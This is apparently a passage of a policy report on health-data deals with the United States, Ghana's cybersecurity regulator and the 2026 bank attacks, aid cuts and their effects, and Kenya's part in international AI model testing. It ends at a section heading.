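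Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* compares seven signed agreements. The American advocacy group notes that many vaccines combine material from several samples, so the United States could dispute whether a given vaccine came "primarily" from any single country. The ten recipients would also owe nothing under WHO's future annex. Some governments negotiated better terms, including Uganda, which obtained a promise of access "proportional to country needs". At least 11 African states have signed sample agreements, while the Africa Group has been arguing in Geneva for nearly the opposite arrangement.

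Other countries rejected their deals. Zimbabwe did so in February 2026, partly over samples and data. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, complained that the country would supply raw materials for science with no assurance of getting the products. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States announced in September that it had ended all health aid to Zimbabwe. Ghana declined in April. Its data protection chief, Arnold Kavaarpuo, said the proposal would have let ten American entities use health data without Ghana's prior approval, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), published by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

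Zambia got better terms. In October its health minister announced a revised deal that provides US$1.5 billion in American funding over five years and does not commit the country to sharing samples or individual health records. Earlier talks had stalled after the United States tied the aid to an agreement on critical minerals. Those minerals may have given Zambia bargaining power that a country without them would lack.

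Kenya was the first country to sign. It says it never agreed to share specimens, but it did sign a data-sharing agreement. Civil society groups sued, and in December 2025 the High Court suspended the deal. The Court of Appeal later let it go ahead while the case continued, judging that a suspension endangered patients who depended on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment (allAfrica, *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal*, 2026). On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both agreements void and refused the government's request for a 30-day delay.

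The judge, Patricia Nyaundi, held that the executive cannot bind Kenyans to such an agreement without meaningful public participation, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a report by the Kenyan legal group KELIN. Because this ground concerns how the government reached the agreements, the ruling may allow a similar deal after proper consultation.

In these deals the African governments mostly had the weaker bargaining position, because they were negotiating with the funder of their HIV clinics. Indonesia had gained leverage by withholding virus samples that WHO and vaccine makers needed.

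### Would data about AI give states similar leverage?

Lower-income states have speakers of low-resource languages, users whose needs differ from those of users in rich countries, and records of how AI systems fail in local clinics and offices, all of which AI developers could use. A government might hope to get testing access, money or training in return for providing access to them, much as Indonesia's refusal to send virus samples helped to win a share of vaccines.

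Even with viruses, this leverage is limited. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that it is unreliable because countries share the same material with several parties and companies can often find the pathogen elsewhere. Omicron, for example, was already in the Netherlands when South Africa reported it. Love, who works on access to medicines, also warns that tracing a product to a particular sample may be impractical.

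Languages are even harder to withhold. AI companies can collect text from the web, buy recordings or hire speakers, including those living abroad. The Rwandan health study gathered thousands of recordings in three weeks with the help of the national health programme, but a company that wanted everyday speech would not need such help. Swahili is spoken in several countries, so one government's refusal would achieve little. Developers also receive the questions their users type. A data protection law can restrict what they do with this material, but only if a regulator can detect violations.

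Records of AI failures are the closest equivalent to virus samples. A developer may see that a health worker asked about a feverish child and what the model answered, but not whether the child recovered. A health ministry could link the model's answers to patients' outcomes if its clinics recorded when they used AI and what happened afterwards. These records would help show whether a model is safe in that setting, and a company could not easily gather them without the ministry.

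But developers need failure records less than vaccine makers need viruses. A company can sell a chatbot without knowing how often it harms patients, unless a buyer or regulator demands evidence. Heymann's objection would also apply, since a ministry that kept quiet about a dangerous fault to bargain could leave patients in other countries exposed to it.

Love's alternative for medicines may suit AI better. He suggests that governments enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise or buy a product, whatever the origin of the samples behind it. A health ministry could refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier allowed independent tests and reported failures. This would work for systems the state buys or licenses, but not for the general chatbots that citizens use on their phones. A supplier might also leave a small market rather than accept the terms. Suppliers would find it harder to ignore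 several states buying together, but those states would have to keep to common terms, which the Africa Group's members did not manage when the United States approached them one at a time.

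## Ghana's cybersecurity authority and the use of maturity scores

A government that imposes conditions on technology suppliers needs an agency to check whether they comply. Ghana has built such an agency for cybersecurity over the past decade, with help from the World Bank, the United States, the Council of Europe and others. Its Cyber Security Authority has its own law, its own budget and more than 100 staff, and Ghana has risen quickly in the international rankings of cyber preparedness. In late November 2026 attackers disrupted many of the country's banks for days, so its rankings can be compared with how it fared in a real emergency.

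### From a response team to a regulator

Ghana set up a national computer emergency response team, CERT-GH, in 2014 to collect reports of cyberattacks, help victims recover and warn other organisations at risk. CERT-GH had few staff, and the country had no official place to report an attack, so the team learned of very few attacks. Meanwhile, millions of Ghanaians were using the internet on phones with weak security, and criminal gangs recruited young men to run online scams known locally as sakawa. In 2016 hackers broke into the electoral commission's website to display false results.

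President Nana Akufo-Addo made cybersecurity a priority in 2017. His government brought eight ministries into one council, appointed a national adviser and opened a secretariat with three staff. The secretariat had 16 staff by 2018, when it became the National Cyber Security Centre, but without a stable budget it struggled to plan ahead or hire specialists. The Cybersecurity Act of 2020 turned the centre into a statutory regulator, the Cyber Security Authority. According to the Africa Center's *Learning from Ghana's Multistakeholder Approach to Cyber Security* (2024), the authority houses CERT-GH and helps coordinate the response to major attacks. It also licenses companies that sell cybersecurity services and can act against banks, electricity suppliers and other critical operators that neglect their security. The authority began with 30 staff and had more than 100 by 2023.

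The fullest account of these reforms is *Ghana*, by Collett and de Salins (2023), a World Bank case study. A donor trust fund paid for it, and the authority's staff helped prepare it. Its dates and staff numbers are probably reliable, but its claims about results should be read with more caution.

### Donors and a president's ambition

Several donors take credit for the same institutions. Collett and de Salins report that the World Bank's eGhana project helped pay to set up and run CERT-GH. *Ghana* (2024), a case study by Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), lists both CERT-GH and the authority as milestones that Ghana reached with American support. Both accounts may be true, but they make it hard to tell what any one donor's money achieved.

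The World Bank's three digital projects in Ghana since 2006 were worth US$498 million, including about US$20 million for cybersecurity. The second project paid for a system to manage incidents, a contact centre and a forensics laboratory for recovering evidence from computers and phones. It also paid foreign consultants to advise on procedures, so that Ghanaian officials could eventually run the services and train their colleagues. The Council of Europe's GLACY+ project trained law enforcement officials. Ghana ratified the Council's treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, in 2018.

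President Akufo-Addo was the authority's domestic sponsor. His slogan was "Ghana Beyond Aid", and his government intended from the start to stop relying on consultants. Strong support from one president carries a risk, since the next may see the institution as a rival's project. John Dramani Mahama, of the other main party, took office in January 2025. His government appointed a new director-general but kept the authority, which meets one part of the test of durable capacity.

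The authority still has donor support. The World Bank's third project, worth US$200 million, began in 2023 and is helping to set up a cybersecurity team for the health sector. Collett and de Salins conclude that the authority can do its job without international experts. That is plausible as far as staffing goes, since its staff are local, but Collett and de Salins do not report what share of the authority's running costs the state pays.

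The 2020 Act set up a Cybersecurity Fund, which can receive public money as well as fees. In 2023 the authority started licensing cybersecurity companies and accrediting professionals. Licence fees give a regulator income that no donor can withdraw, but they may also tempt it to issue many licences and spend little time checking the holders.

### Evidence of work done

Much of the published evidence is about activity. By 2023 the authority had helped train more than 51,000 civil servants, and people had used its hotline, mobile app and other reporting channels more than 50,000 times. Three of about a dozen planned sector teams were working. The Cyber Security Authority's *Ghana's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) Ecosystem* assigns these teams to the Bank of Ghana, the telecoms regulator and the state's IT agency.

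The reporting channels are an improvement on 2014, when CERT-GH had little idea what attacks the country was facing. But the figure counts only requests for help. Collett and de Salins do not report how many cases the authority resolved, how many led to a conviction, or how many companies it refused a licence. The number of refusals would be particularly useful, because a regulator that never refuses a licence may not be checking applicants.

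Collett and de Salins's main example of a response to a real attack is from 2022, when criminals used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, against Ghana's electricity sector. Some customers lost power for up to a week. They write that the authority coordinated an immediate response and that the damage would have been much worse before the reforms. That may be right, but they offer no comparison to support it, and a week-long outage is still serious. They also point out that Ghana.gov, the government's online services portal, has had no serious breach since it opened in 2021. Without knowing how often attackers tried to break in, it is hard to tell whether good defences or luck explains this.

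### The attacks on Ghana's banks in 2026

The attacks on the banks were a much harder test. From about 25 November 2026, banking apps failed and customers could not reliably transfer money between banks, pay by QR code or use mobile money, the phone-based accounts many Ghanaians rely on. *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) lists Fidelity Bank, GCB Bank and Access Bank among those affected. According to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026), the central bank, the Bank of Ghana (BoG), blamed an "agent swarm", a large group of AI agents working together.

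Officials responded by lowering the limits on mobile money and bank transfers, taking some apps offline and keeping branches open longer. On 29 November the authority announced that it was working with the central bank, commercial banks and phone companies, and threatened to act against institutions that had broken the law (Ghanaian Times, *Cyber Security Authority assures public of coordinated response*, 2026). The next day Mahama ordered a task force chaired by the authority. Its members included the central bank, the police and the three main mobile money companies, and it had seven days to deliver a preliminary report (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026).

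On 1 December Abubakar Issaka, the head of Ghana's association of cybersecurity experts, called the banks' recovery from cyberattacks "not impressive". He said in Mensah's *Banks' slow recovery from cyberattacks exposes failure to test incident response plans* (2026) that the banks had evidently not rehearsed their response. In a proper drill, an institution simulates an attack during normal operations and times its recovery. Another consultant, Martin Ofori-Atta Williams, blamed outdated systems and old firewalls. The attacks had not ended by 4 December, when *BoG says containing AI-powered cyberattacks remains the immediate priority* (2026) was published.

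The amount stolen, if any, is in dispute. The central bank found no sign that anyone had compromised customers' deposits. Opposition members of parliament reported complaints from people who had lost money, but could not give a total. They demanded that the authority and the central bank explain themselves to parliamentary committees (The New Statesman's *Ghanaian parliament demands probe into banking cyberattacks* (2026)).

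The outage alone is not a fair measure of the authority. Banks run their own computers, and the attackers may have been skilled enough to break into well-defended ones. Parliament's majority leader, James Agalga, pointed out that hackers had recently reached HSBC, the BBC and Salesforce through a shared supplier (Ghanaian Times' *Majority leader in parliament calls for stronger cyber security measures* (2026)). The authority was also able to bring everyone together within days, which would have been difficult in 2016, when several bodies had overlapping duties and nobody was in charge.

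Issaka's complaint is still relevant to the authority, because banks are critical operators under the 2020 Act and the authority can require them to prepare. If they had never rehearsed a recovery, the authority either had not asked them to or had not checked. The authority also chairs the task force, which has been told to look for failures of governance and compliance, among other things. It is therefore in effect investigating its own supervision as well as the banks, and an outside reviewer would be better placed to examine that supervision.

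### Police powers for a regulator

A year before the attacks, the authority had asked for much wider powers. On 1 October 2025 it published a draft amendment to the 2020 Act, which International IDEA's *Critics sound alarm over Ghana's draft cybersecurity amendments* (2025) summarises. Under the draft, the authority's officers could arrest suspects, search premises and seize property. The authority could freeze assets, obtain private data under a court order and, with the attorney general's approval, prosecute cybercrime itself. The draft also created offences of cyberbullying, cyberstalking and spreading false information, with prison terms of up to ten years.

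Critics objected mainly to vague offences, which they said could catch ordinary speech, and to the authority's proposed role. The Media Foundation for West Africa (MFWA) warned that prosecutors could use the cyberbullying clause against satire, activism and legitimate criticism, and a critic of the bill told MyJoyOnline that in the wrong hands such laws could target political opponents. Rainbow Radio reported that the Institute for Liberty and Policy Innovation, a Ghanaian policy group, asked whether a body set up to coordinate and advise should take on the powers of police, prosecutor and judge. The Ghana Journalists Association supported a stronger law but wanted Parliament to consult the media and digital rights experts first, according to CADE's *Ghanaian journalists warn proposed cybersecurity amendments could affect press freedom*.

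The government argued that the 2020 Act needed updating to deal with newer online threats and that the agencies enforcing it needed stronger powers. The draft included some safeguards, requiring a judge to approve access to private data and the attorney general to approve prosecutions. These safeguards do not address the objection to vague offences, because a judge has to apply the law as Parliament wrote it. They also do little about arrests and searches, for which MFWA wanted judicial oversight and clear limits. The consultation closed on 14 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ghana* (2025).

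The bank attacks have strengthened the case for a more powerful authority, and Agalga has called for stronger laws and more investment in it. But only some of the proposed powers would have been useful. Freezing accounts quickly might have stopped stolen money from leaving the country. Compulsory drills might have helped banks restore their apps, but an offence of spreading false information would not have.

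The authority also relies on people to report attacks. A bank or newspaper that fears a search may hesitate to call the hotline, so powers meant to make the authority more effective could deprive it of some of the information it needs.

### How Oxford rates a country

The Oxford centre developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) to assess whole countries, and first applied it in 2014. According to GCSCC (2024), the model has five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture, knowledge and skills, law, and the control of risks through standards and technology. The culture dimension includes whether ordinary users recognise a scam and trust online services.

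Assessors place a country at one of five stages on each part of the model. At the start-up stage, little exists beyond discussion. At the formative stage, some activities have begun but are new or disorganised. At the established stage, the main elements are working. At the strategic stage, the country has decided which elements matter most and funds them accordingly, and at the dynamic stage it can adapt quickly as threats change.

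A review usually begins with an invitation from the government. Researchers spend several days in the country, holding separate discussions with groups such as ministries, police, banks, phone companies, universities and civil society. They compare the answers with a list of indicators and ask for evidence. A country reaches a stage only if it meets all the indicators for that stage. The researchers fill gaps with documents and further interviews, then send a draft report to the government for comment.

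This is more demanding than a questionnaire that one ministry fills in, because a bank can contradict an official who says that banks and government share information. But the researchers mostly rely on what people tell them. They do not attack a network to see whether anyone notices, or watch a response team handle an emergency.

Oxford reviewed Ghana in 2018 with the World Bank, South Korea's internet security agency and a Norwegian research institute, and placed it at the formative stage. GCSCC's case study, which the Ghanaian government approved, credits the review with helping to bring about reforms, including the national adviser, the council of ministers and their technical working group. Collett and de Salins date all three to 2017, so the review can't have caused them. It may still have helped officials set priorities and persuade donors. Ghana created the authority two years after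 the review.

Ghana's best-known result comes from a different rating, the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Ghana rose from 86th in 2017 to 43rd in 2021, and reached the top tier in 2024. The index mainly measures government commitment in areas such as law, organisation and international cooperation. Passing the Act, creating the authority and ratifying two cybercrime treaties were therefore almost certain to improve Ghana's position, whether or not its banks had become harder to attack. Collett and de Salins cite the rise as a measurable improvement in readiness, but much of it comes from counting the same reforms again.

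### Do higher scores go with better results?

*Cybersecurity capacity-building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) compared maturity scores with national outcomes for internet users in 73 countries that the Oxford model had covered. Most of the countries were at a low, formative stage. The more mature ones had better outcomes, even after the study accounted for other possible explanations, such as wealth and the scale of internet use.

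This is the best evidence that the model measures something useful, but the researchers compared different countries rather than following the same ones as their scores changed. A well-run state may do well on the checklist and also protect its citizens better for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity programmes, and adjusting for wealth only partly removes that problem. Creese and her colleagues also work at the centre that designed the model.

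*The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building* (Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, 2021), a companion paper, shows that these background factors, national development and the scale of internet use, explained most of the differences between countries in attitudes and habits such as trust online. The countries that scored higher or lower than those factors predicted would be good places to study what assistance adds. Oxford began reassessing countries in 2019, so researchers can increasingly check whether a country's outcomes improve after its score does.

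### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Public health offers a much better test of such ratings, because Covid struck almost every country soon after assessors had scored them. WHO's Joint External Evaluation, which began in 2016, is voluntary. A government first assesses itself in 19 areas, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response, and its officials then agree scores from one to five with a visiting team of foreign experts. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University, uses public information to rate 195 countries, whether or not they want a rating. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later recorded very high death tolls from Covid.

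Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in the journal *Epidemiology and Infection*, compared both ratings with reported Covid deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two ratings were closely correlated with each other but only weakly with deaths, and countries with higher scores reported somewhat more deaths. The ratings also explained little about how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mostly on how much travel they had from China. The share of people aged 65 or over did predict deaths, and once the researchers adjusted for it, the Global Health Security Index had no significant effect.

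Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a different conclusion after making two corrections. They replaced reported Covid deaths with excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number that a reference country's death rates would produce in a population with the same mix of ages. Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower ratios, even after the researchers adjusted for income.

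An invented example shows why these corrections matter. Suppose a rich, ageing country with a high preparedness score reports 2,000 Covid deaths per million people, and a poor, young country with a low score reports 100. The rich country appears to have done 20 times worse, but the poor country tests few people and misses most of its deaths. If the excess deaths are 2,200 and 900 per million, the rich country has done about two and a half times worse. Covid is also far more dangerous for old people, so the reference death rates might predict 2,750 deaths per million in the rich country and 600 in the poor one. The rich country then has 0.8 times its predicted deaths and the poor country 1.5 times, so the better-prepared country did better.

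Both problems made countries with low scores look better. Those countries tend to be poorer and so have younger populations, and the weak laboratories and registries that lower their scores also leave deaths unrecorded. Adjusting for age removed the apparent harm from preparedness in Haider's analysis. The further correction for missing deaths explains much of the remaining difference between the two papers, though they also covered different periods.

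Ledesma and colleagues' result is uncertain, however. They used excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid deaths, the association did not appear. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so every estimate for them comes from a model, and the result depends on which model is right. Some of the researchers had also helped to produce the index they were testing. The early judgement against the scores seems premature, and the later evidence in their favour seems modest.

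### What UNESCO's AI assessment counts

UNESCO offers a similar exercise for AI. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and in 2023 UNESCO published the Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments see how far they are from meeting the Recommendation. A national expert works with UNESCO and a group of local officials and specialists to gather statistics and answer questions in five areas: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. The resulting country report makes recommendations but does not rank countries, so governments have less reason to make their answers look good than they do with the Global Cybersecurity Index.

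The questions cover topics such as whether a country has an AI strategy and a data protection law, how much it spends on research, how many people are online, and what computing infrastructure it has. These are useful to a ministry planning its first AI policy. But they show little about whether anyone in the country can test an AI system, so a government whose AI safety institute had never tested a model could still do well on the questions about policy and institutions.

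The assessment could still identify such an institute by chance, since the national expert interviews people outside government and a university researcher might mention that the institute does no testing. But that depends on whom the expert asks and on whether the official partners, who comment on the report, are willing to publish it. Asking directly would be more reliable. UNESCO already has a separate tool for examining individual AI systems, the Ethical Impact Assessment, and the expert could ask how many of these the institute had completed and which purchases had changed as a result.

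Even that would rely on documents. A stronger test would be a drill, of the kind Ghana's banks apparently neglected. An outside body could give the institute a chatbot with faults known only to the outsiders, such as wrong drug doses in one local language, and count how many the institute's staff found in a month. This would cost little, and repeating it every year or two would show whether the institute kept the skill after those staff left. The results would also provide an outcome against which to check AI maturity scores, something pandemic preparedness scores lacked until Covid-19.

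## What survived the United States aid cuts of 2025

Donors rarely stop paying all at once, so claims that aid has built lasting capacity are seldom properly tested. In January 2025 the new American administration paused foreign aid, and by 1 July it had closed USAID, the government's main aid agency. Officials and clinic managers who had expected years of support had to find out within weeks what they could do without it.

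The cuts did not test all programmes equally. The US CDC, which trains disease investigators and supports laboratories, kept paying for much of its work abroad, so some of the programmes that survived never lost their main funder.

### How much the money fell

In March 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the cancellation of 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, or 5,200 contracts, according to CBS News' *Secretary of state says 83% of USAID programs are being canceled*. Two weeks earlier his department had put the number at 5,800. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) puts the cuts at 86 per cent of USAID's awards and 41 per cent of the State Department's.

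The cancellations were smaller by value. Ainsworth (2025), in *Has USAID spending been cut by less than we thought?*, reported an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, that they covered about 34 per cent of USAID's spending. The estimate, based on leaked lists, suggests that officials mostly cancelled smaller awards. American aid payments fell further, from US$68 billion in 2024 to US$32 billion in 2025 according to Context (2025), although it published the second figure before the year ended.

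Other donors were cutting aid too. Kent (2025), in *The UK, Germany and Canada have slashed foreign aid this year*, reported that reductions would steepen in 2026. Britain closed its Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories in Africa and Asia, including the SeqAfrica centres, to track drug-resistant infections. Global health financing fell by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. A laboratory that lost American money may therefore have lost another donor in the same year.

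### Work that stopped

Democracy programmes suffered most. The United States had been the largest single-country donor to this field, and it cancelled 97 per cent of its projects for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding. The Global Democracy Coalition, an alliance of organisations that work in it, describes damage to civil society groups and independent media.

The aid cuts may affect election commissions indirectly. Ghana's identification machines broke down less often where domestic observers were present, so equipment may become less reliable in countries whose observer groups lose their funding.

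The election commissions in Kenya and Timor-Leste have kept operating, but the cuts were not a severe test for either, because Kenya buys its own election technology and Timor-Leste's main recent donor was Japan. Elsewhere, the effect on a commission that relied on American advisers between elections may not be visible until its next national election.

Household surveys also stalled. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, which USAID funded, interviewers visit thousands of homes to ask about births, child deaths, vaccination and illness. Health ministries without a complete register of births and deaths use these surveys to plan. *African leaders and regional institutions*, an article about malaria programmes, lists them among the work that the cuts disrupted and reports that the malaria surveys planned for 2025 in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria stalled.

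Surveys are easy to cut because a ministry can postpone one without any patient going untreated that week. Losing them also hides the effects of other cuts, since an evaluator cannot compare child deaths before and after 2025 if nobody counted them.

### Work that shrank

In August 2025, laboratory directors and senior specialists from 15 African countries met in Mombasa. Several reported late deliveries of reagents, unserviced equipment and trouble moving samples (Onywera, Njouom and colleagues, 2026, *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks*). In an earlier survey of 30 countries by Africa CDC and the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, more than half relied on donors for core laboratory work, and half could not keep services going for more than three months without outside support.

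That survey is unpublished, and an estimate of how long a laboratory could last does not show whether or when it closed. Some of the laboratories' problems predate the cuts. Donors had rarely paid for maintenance, and the directors described machines that staff had abandoned because service contracts cost too much.

Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 government health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025 for *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*. Staff at 24 facilities reported changes because of the cuts. Health workers described shortages of medicines and diagnostic tests, layoffs of American-funded colleagues and difficulty using electronic medical records. Problems with tests and records hinder disease surveillance as well as patient care, because a district cannot spot an unusual cluster of cases if its clinics don't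 test for or record them.

The Zambian figure comes from districts picked for a study of a charity's programmes, so it is not a national estimate. The researchers had no matching survey from before the freeze, and they asked directly whether USAID's cuts had caused changes, which may have encouraged staff to blame the cuts. Still, ten facilities reported no such changes.

The effect of the aid cuts is harder to judge in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Health officials think the first related death occurred on 20 April, but the government did not declare an outbreak until 15 May. By then the virus may have been spreading for weeks or months, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026). The usual field tests were not designed for the rare Bundibugyo virus, and samples had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa.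 Both problems would have slowed detection even without the cuts.

An American official said USAID had no person or programme in the region that would have detected the outbreak, according to a CNN report carried by KION. The official was defending the government's decision, but the strain and the distance do explain much of the delay. Weaker sample transport, which the directors in Mombasa had linked to the cuts, could have added to the delay.

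### Work that continued

The same directors singled out Uganda and South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, as countries whose laboratories kept working through the funding gap. Onywera and colleagues attribute this to larger contributions from national budgets and to stable leadership. During the Ebola outbreak of early 2025, Uganda's government moved its own resources to laboratories and restored the network that carries samples there from clinics.

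Some caution is necessary because staff of both countries' national laboratories co-wrote the paper. Uganda's health system as a whole depended heavily on donors, who paid 46 per cent of the country's health spending in 2020/21, according to *Article processing charges and health research output in low-income countries*. More than 2,000 health workers lost their jobs in the cuts. The outbreak came in the same month as the freeze, so ministers had an unusually strong reason to find money for laboratories, and they had help from WHO and Africa CDC.

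American funding for Uganda's disease investigators did not disappear either. In 2026 the CDC offered a new five-year grant for epidemiology training, laboratories, surveillance and emergency centres in Uganda, continuing an earlier one. The fellowship's survival is therefore weak evidence of whether Uganda could pay for it.

Better evidence comes from the Middle East and North Africa. In May 2025, officials and graduates of epidemiology training programmes from nine countries met in Amman. *Advancing institutionalization and sustainability of field epidemiology training programs* (Khader, Al-waleedi and colleagues, 2025) compares how each country paid for its programme. Jordan, Morocco and Iraq (an upper-middle-income state) had secured money from their own governments, while Afghanistan and Yemen still relied mostly on donors.

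Jordan began its programme in 1998 and later made it a required part of the training for a medical specialty. Graduates now lead nearly all the health ministry's directorates. The programme therefore has a steady supply of trainees, and supporters in the ministry when officials divide up the budget. Afghanistan and Yemen have also had wars and much poorer governments, so programme design is only part of the explanation. The three self-funded programmes had less aid to lose in 2025 because their governments had begun paying earlier. None of them lost its main donor that year and then found a replacement.

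Ghana's Cyber Security Authority also kept working through 2025 and 2026, but the United States had been only one of its backers, alongside the Ghanaian state and the World Bank. Its survival shows that Ghana did not depend on the United States for this function, though the authority may still need other donors.

### Why some functions lasted

Most of the work that lasted had a second funder before January 2025. In Jordan that was the health ministry, and in Ghana the state and the World Bank. The household surveys relied much more on one funder. How soon a government notices a failure seems to matter too, since a health minister hears about an unconfirmed Ebola case within days but may not miss a malaria survey for years.

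Uganda kept its Ebola laboratories running in the same year that its malaria survey stalled, so national wealth and good leadership cannot fully explain which programs survived. A country can therefore have durable capacity in one function and none in another, even within one ministry.

An earlier funding cut can also prepare an organisation for a later one. St. Francis Health Care Services, a Ugandan charity, lost about US$125,000 after the United States partly cut HIV funding over Uganda's 2014 Anti-Homosexuality Act. It laid off 18 of its 48 employees until the money came back, and then looked for other sources of income, according to Michigan Public (2025). Having more donors protects an organisation if one leaves, but less so if several cut funding in the same year.

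Domestic funding may make a function durable, or it may just show which functions a government already valued. Jordan's ministry may pay for epidemiology training because graduates of the program run the ministry, in which case a budget line alone would do less to protect programs in other countries. Most of the evidence comes from the first eight months after the cuts, when some laboratories could still draw on stored reagents, and much of it is what managers told researchers.

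### Who is supposed to pay from now on

The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) blamed the old system for the dependency. It said that non-governmental organisations had repeatedly promised to hand work over to local governments but had made little progress, because they had incentives to keep themselves going. This criticism has some merit, since much American aid paid outsiders to do the work. But the US government closed the programmes before negotiating the handover, so health ministries had little time to prepare.

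The negotiations produced the health agreements that also led to the disputes over samples and data. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, most of them African. According to Think Global Health, 35 of the agreements are together worth at least US$26.7 billion, of which the recipient governments are to pay about 40 per cent. Most run from 2026 to 2030, with US funding falling as the recipient government's contribution rises.

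The share that each country is to pay varies widely. Nigeria promised about US$3 billion, 59 per cent of its package, and Botswana promised 78 per cent over three years, while Malawi, Mozambique and several others are to pay less than a quarter. According to Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026), American funding across 18 agreements will be 59 per cent lower in 2030 than in 2024, and funding for Rwanda will be 97 per cent lower.

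Domestic money will not always fill the gap. In 11 of the 20 agreements with yearly figures, the combined total shrinks, by nearly 19 per cent on average by 2030. Uganda's total rises slightly, but its government has promised to increase health spending faster than independent forecasters expect. *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker from the American health policy organisation KFF, warns that some of the promised sums may include what governments were already spending. If so, the totals overstate how much money will replace the lost aid.

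A government that misses its target can lose American funding, even if a currency crash or debt crisis caused the shortfall. According to the Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand* (2026), every published agreement sets penalties for missing targets, but only Nigeria's has a clause that might apply if the United States fails to pay. None of the agreements was operating by late July 2026. Detailed handover plans were due by 1 October but were still not public in November.

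Countries without an agreement will be a harder test. Namibia, Ghana and Zimbabwe have refused the American terms, and the United States has refused further aid to South Africa, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*.

PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had helped to maintain about 1,700 laboratories and train disease investigators, according to *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.'s Work on Diseases Abroad* (Mandavilli, 2026). Under a plan due to start on 1 October 2026, the CDC would lose its own budget for this work, and countries would choose the agency's services from a priced list of 34 items. Surveillance for emerging diseases, for example, would cost between US$105,372 and US$418,898 a year.

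Countries receiving more than US$125 million in American aid would have to buy a minimum package that includes training for disease investigators. Only nine of the signatories were above that threshold in June. The rest could drop the training, and current and former officials told Mandavilli that they expected governments to buy as little as possible. The State Department replied that it expected the CDC's overseas funding to increase. *CDC closes 2 offices in Africa as Trump ties health aid* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the CDC closed two of its African offices in October.

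One advantage of a priced list is that it makes a government decide whether it wants a service enough to pay for it. But prevention is easy to postpone, as the household surveys were, and a health minister who has just taken on the cost of HIV drugs may not pay to look for diseases that have not yet appeared.

Kenya's agreement has the most detailed plan for staff. The United States was to contribute US$1.6 billion over five years if Kenya raised its health spending. The required increases were to rise from KSh 10 billion in 2026/27 to KSh 50 billion in 2029/30, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Ends 'NGO Industrial Complex' Model in New Health Deal With Kenya*. They total KSh 115 billion, or about US$890 million.

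Officials were to match each type of American-funded health worker to an existing government post and then move the workers to Kenya's payroll. The United States would pay the salaries of 515 laboratory workers until 2027, and Kenya would pay them from 2028, according to Nation's *Sh2bn US deal to boost Kenya's disease surveillance response*. Radio Generation reports that Kenya was also to absorb 13,293 other health workers by 2028. The plan is sensible because it names the posts and the date, so anyone can check in 2028 whether those people are still at work. But the High Court ruled against the agreement in December 2026, which leaves the plan without a legal basis.

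## Kenya and the joint international tests of AI models

Help with AI evaluation has not yet faced anything like the aid cuts of 2025, because most of it is too new. Kenya is the best example of what this help involves. It belongs to the International Network, through which governments test AI models together. Kenyan staff have written some of the test tasks and judged how models answer in Kiswahili (Swahili), while institutes in richer countries ran the models.

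### The Network and its members

Governments launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The UK government, which became coordinator, said the change reflected the group's evolving priorities.

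All ten were still members in 2026. In February the Network published practices its members agree on for automated evaluations. NIST announced the publication for the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members met again in Seoul in the summer and completed their first guidance document for independent evaluators. It covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists accompanying papers from Singapore, Canada and France, but none from Kenya.

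The Network has published three joint tests, the last in July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and had found none by October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The Network therefore now produces guidance more often than tests, and Kenya has fewer chances to practise.

### Who does the work in Kenya

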